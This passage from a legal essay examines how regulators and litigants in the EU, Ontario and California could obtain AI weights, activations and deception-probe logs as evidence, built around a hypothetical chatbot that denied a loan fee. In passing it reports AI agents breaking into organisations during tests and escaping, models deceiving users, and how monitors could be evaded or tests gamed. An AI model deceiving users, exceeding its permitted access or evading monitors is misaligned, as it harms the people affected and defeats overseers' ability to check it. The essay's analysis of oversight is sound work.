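The developer has since updated the borrower's chatbot, but her case depends on what it did with the previous version. Losing the old weights would hurt her most if she needed to prove that the chatbot internally represented the fee while denying it. It would matter much less to a claim that the developer ignored a warning, because the log entry dates from the day of the reply. The loss would also hurt the developer, which couldn't easily show that the probe had mistaken an ordinary negative sentence for a lie, and a jury might wonder why a company that was confident in its chatbot hadn't kept a copy.

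## Regulators' demands and the rules outside US courts

The borrower can't examine the inside of the developer's model unless a judge gives her expert access, but a regulator may not need a lawsuit at all. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has unusually wide powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and usually underlie chatbots like the lender's. Those powers extend to a model's weights and very probably to its activations, though the Commission doesn't appear to have used them except to ask questions.

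### Questions and evaluations

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company that provides a general-purpose model for the documentation the act makes it keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. A log of probe scores could fall within that if the Commission were checking how the company monitors its model. But the request must state its purpose, which has to relate to a duty under the act. The heaviest duties, such as assessing a model's dangers and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that the act classes as posing "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones), and one wrong answer about a $600 fee is not a risk of that kind.

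Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the company's answers weren't enough to judge compliance or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through APIs, the interfaces other software uses to send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

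On its own, that phrase leaves a lot of room for argument. A language model's source code is a fairly short program, and an evaluator can learn very little from it without the weights. A company could have argued in good faith that Article 92 covered putting questions to a model and reading its code, but not examining the model while it runs.

The Commission removed most of that argument with Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. Under Article 2, access may include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company must also ensure that no technical restriction materially hinders an appropriate evaluation.

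### Does "system state" mean activations?

The regulation doesn't define "system state". The term most naturally refers to activations, since they change with every word the model processes and a researcher can alter them. A company might reply that it means the system prompt, the notes a chatbot saves about a customer, or the settings of the surrounding software. The dispute probably matters less than it seems to, because an evaluator who has the weights and a conversation can compute the activations and change them herself. She could then suppress the model's representation of a fact and watch whether its answer changes, an experiment the borrower would have to argue for at length in a US court.

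The developer's own probe is a harder case because it is a separate set of numbers and arguably not part of the model. The Commission could rely on the wording about employees' access, or request the probe as information under Article 91. If both failed, its experts could train their own probe, but they couldn't reproduce the score in the developer's log.

The Commission can demand only access that suits the aims of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the tools, the components and the deadline, so a company could challenge a demand for everything it has. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to give access, ignores a request for information or answers one misleadingly. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be €300 million for a company with sales of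 €10 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A company answering a readout made by the Commission's experts would face some of the difficulties that defendants had with TrueAllele. The Commission may require it to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. This is sensible, since a developer that could watch the tests could train its model to pass them, but the company may then not know which layer the evaluators read, or whether they tried six probes and kept one. If the Commission relies on the result in its preliminary findings, it must give the company the documents it cites, with other people's secrets removed, and at least 21 days to reply. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can usually see the rest of the file. Unlike a defendant facing TrueAllele, the company also has the model, so it can repeat any test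 that the documents describe in enough detail, although three weeks isn't long to do it.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. But much of the interpretability research on the largest models is done inside the companies that build them, so a strict approach could leave few experienced candidates.

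None of this is much use to the borrower. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and only the company under investigation can ask to see the file. The company may use documents it gets that way only in the Commission's proceedings or related ones about the AI Act. If the file contained a reading that showed the chatbot had made an innocent mistake, the developer couldn't produce the copy it got from the Commission in the borrower's lawsuit and would have to make the reading again.

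### The first requests

Before August 2026 the EU depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe.

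The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's account on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

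The requests look binding despite their title, "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may ignore a "simple request" and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly, whereas a formal decision compels an answer. Mondaq's article describes the same distinction for the finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A company could still object that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn it only about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, not for silence. The companies replied, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), so nobody has tested this argument.

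The Commission is not reported to have asked for weights, activations or scores. But Virkkunen told ECO that it had asked how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. Google runs probes on what users type to Gemini, so a full answer from Google would presumably have to describe them. If a company relied on such probes but left them out, its answer might be incomplete, and the Commission can punish incomplete answers. The Commission could therefore learn that a readout exists without asking about interpretability, while the borrower has no comparable way to find out before she sues.

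Virkkunen also told ECO that the Commission had since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

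Evaluating these incidents would be a much more natural use for readouts than the borrower's fee. A regulator might want to know whether the models represented their targets as real organisations or as part of an exercise. Anthropic's researchers have already used a decoder to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. But the evaluators would need the model versions that carried out the attacks, and the implementing regulation does not require companies to keep old snapshots. The regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Using that power to stop a company deleting a snapshot would extend it, and the company could object that deleting a file creates no such risk.

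The Commission may never ask for access to a company's model. It has said that informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies are its preferred first step, and Article 92 lets it hold similar talks about a company's internal testing before it requests access.

The AI Office also supervises finished AI systems when the same company or group built both the system and the underlying model. According to Mondaq, it can inspect those companies' premises and interview people there. If the developer had built the whole chatbot, an official could ask its engineers how they labelled the probe's training examples, though *Orkem* limits questions that would make the company admit an infringement. If the lender assembled the chatbot from a model it rents, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot instead.

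### When a chatbot injures someone

For private claimants in Europe, the more important law is the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so the borrower couldn't use it to recover her fee.

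Suppose instead that a pharmacy's chatbot tells a man that two medicines are safe to take together, and he ends up in hospital. The developer might cite *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But that case arose under the old directive, which had no rule on software, and a newspaper, unlike a chatbot, doesn't compose a new answer for each reader. A court would probably treat the chatbot as a product, though the developer could still use the case to argue against liability.

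Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The transcript and the hospital records should be enough. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. An existing log of monitor scores easily falls within the evidence a court can order disclosed.

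The man might struggle to explain why he needs a deception score, though. A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a chatbot that wrongly says two medicines are safe together is equally dangerous whether or not it is being deceptive. A score from a probe for harmful medical advice would be far more relevant. So would a reading that showed the model had represented the danger but left it out of the reply. That reading might help to explain the fault, but he can win without proving that the model had represented the danger.

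The directive may also go slightly further than US discovery in making defendants produce evidence that does not exist yet. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, covers documents that the defendant would have to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. Extracting every score the monitor gave to replies about medicines is clearly compiling. Rerunning the old weights to recompute lost activations is less clearly so, because it produces numbers that nobody had stored, and training a new probe goes well beyond compiling. No court has decided how this wording applies to a model's internals.

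A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A file of 49 million activations wouldn't meet that requirement. The developer might instead offer a decoder's description, such as "the assistant is considering a drug interaction". A judge could understand that sentence, but decoders sometimes invent details, and a developer that chose which decoder to run and which sentences to disclose would have considerable control over what the court saw. The score, the threshold for a flag, the error rates and a plain account of the training examples would be harder to read but much safer to rely on. The court could also ask for the decoder's sentences, together with the activations behind them, so that the claimant's expert could run another decoder.

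Under Article 10, if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Unlike the similar presumption about lost evidence in US federal courts, this one doesn't depend on intent. The defendant can rebut it, and a developer that had withheld its monitor's records might then offer them to the court to prove that the chatbot was safe.

If the developer had deleted the old snapshot in the ordinary way before anyone was hurt, it would have nothing to disclose, and the presumption for non-disclosure probably wouldn't apply. But the directive has another presumption that may help the man more. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for him to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the court must presume whichever of these he shows is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and he wouldn't have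 to explain how the AI system worked to show that proof was too difficult. This makes readouts less important to claimants than they would be in an American fraud case. The developer may need them more than the claimant does, to show that the fault lay in something the pharmacy had added to the prompt.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older ones stay under the 1985 rules. But under one of its recitals, a product that a software update substantially modifies counts as newly placed on the market when the change is made, and so does an AI system that changes substantially by continuing to learn. A developer that heavily retrained an old chatbot in 2027 could therefore bring it under the directive.

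### Ontario's proposals

In July 2025 a subcommittee of the Civil Rules Committee in Ontario, Canada, chaired by the appeal judge Peter Lauwers, published possible rules for AI evidence in civil cases and invited comments. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reports that a Toronto lawyers' group worried about how the changes would interact with existing guidelines and with a separate overhaul of the province's civil procedure. The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, fully supported dedicated rules in its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), but objected in an addendum that the proposed rules ignored bias. The subcommittee's minutes had described bias as very hard to detect, which the commission didn't accept as a reason to leave it out.

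The commission's proposed disclosure rule would require a party to provide evidence that the output of "the software or program" is "valid and reliable". That wording would cover a probe, an autoencoder or a decoder without any argument about whether logistic regression counts as artificial intelligence, a question that troubled the American drafters of Rule 707. Like the American proposal, it would also leave a claimant who offers the developer's own score in the awkward position of having to show that the score is valid and reliable.

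The point about bias also applies to deception probes, even though no one can discriminate against a chatbot. Suppose the developer trained its probe only on English transcripts, and the probe gave high scores to many honest replies in French. The logs of French-speaking borrowers in Ontario would then contain many false alarms. If the error ran the other way, the logs would miss real lies. A single error rate for all conversations would hide either problem, but a rule that required evidence on bias would give the other side a reason to ask for separate error rates for each language.

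### Compelled speech in California

American companies can object that forcing them to publish something about their models violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, an objection that doesn't arise in the same form in Europe. They also argue that making them publish trade secrets takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The main test of both arguments is *X.AI v. Bonta*, a challenge by Elon Musk's AI company to California's training-data law, AB 2013.

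The law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including details such as the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. It doesn't require them to disclose weights, a model's architecture or the full contents of the data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The case matters to readouts only because its reasoning could apply to a future law requiring developers to publish information about a model's internals.

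In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't shown what was distinctive about its own. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he credited the company with "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though that wasn't enough for an injunction.

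xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, and the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. By 28 November the court hadn't published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

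A developer resisting a law on readouts could make a better trade-secret argument than xAI did. It could identify the exact layer its monitor reads and the examples used to train it, and explain that publishing them would help people write requests that slip past the monitor. Lawmakers could respond by letting companies withhold such details. The research group LawAI points out that California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

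Whether free-speech law allows the government to compel a disclosure depends largely on how the finding is worded. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, the government can generally make businesses disclose facts about what they sell if the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement isn't too burdensome. "Our monitor flagged 120 of every 10,000 replies" would probably qualify, but "Our chatbot deceived customers in 1.2% of conversations" is a conclusion the company would dispute, quite possibly with good reason, since most of those flags could be false alarms.

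A ruling on climate reporting gives this distinction some support. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A count of flags looks more like the first kind of report, and an estimate of how often a chatbot deceives people more like the second. The comparison is imperfect because indirect emissions are also a quantity, though companies have to estimate them from what their suppliers and customers do.

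These objections are much weaker against a demand that doesn't involve publication. If a state attorney general investigated the lender for misleading borrowers and subpoenaed the developer's monitor logs, the developer would mostly argue about relevance, burden and confidentiality, as it would with the borrower. It couldn't easily claim that giving an investigator a number it had already recorded was compelled speech.
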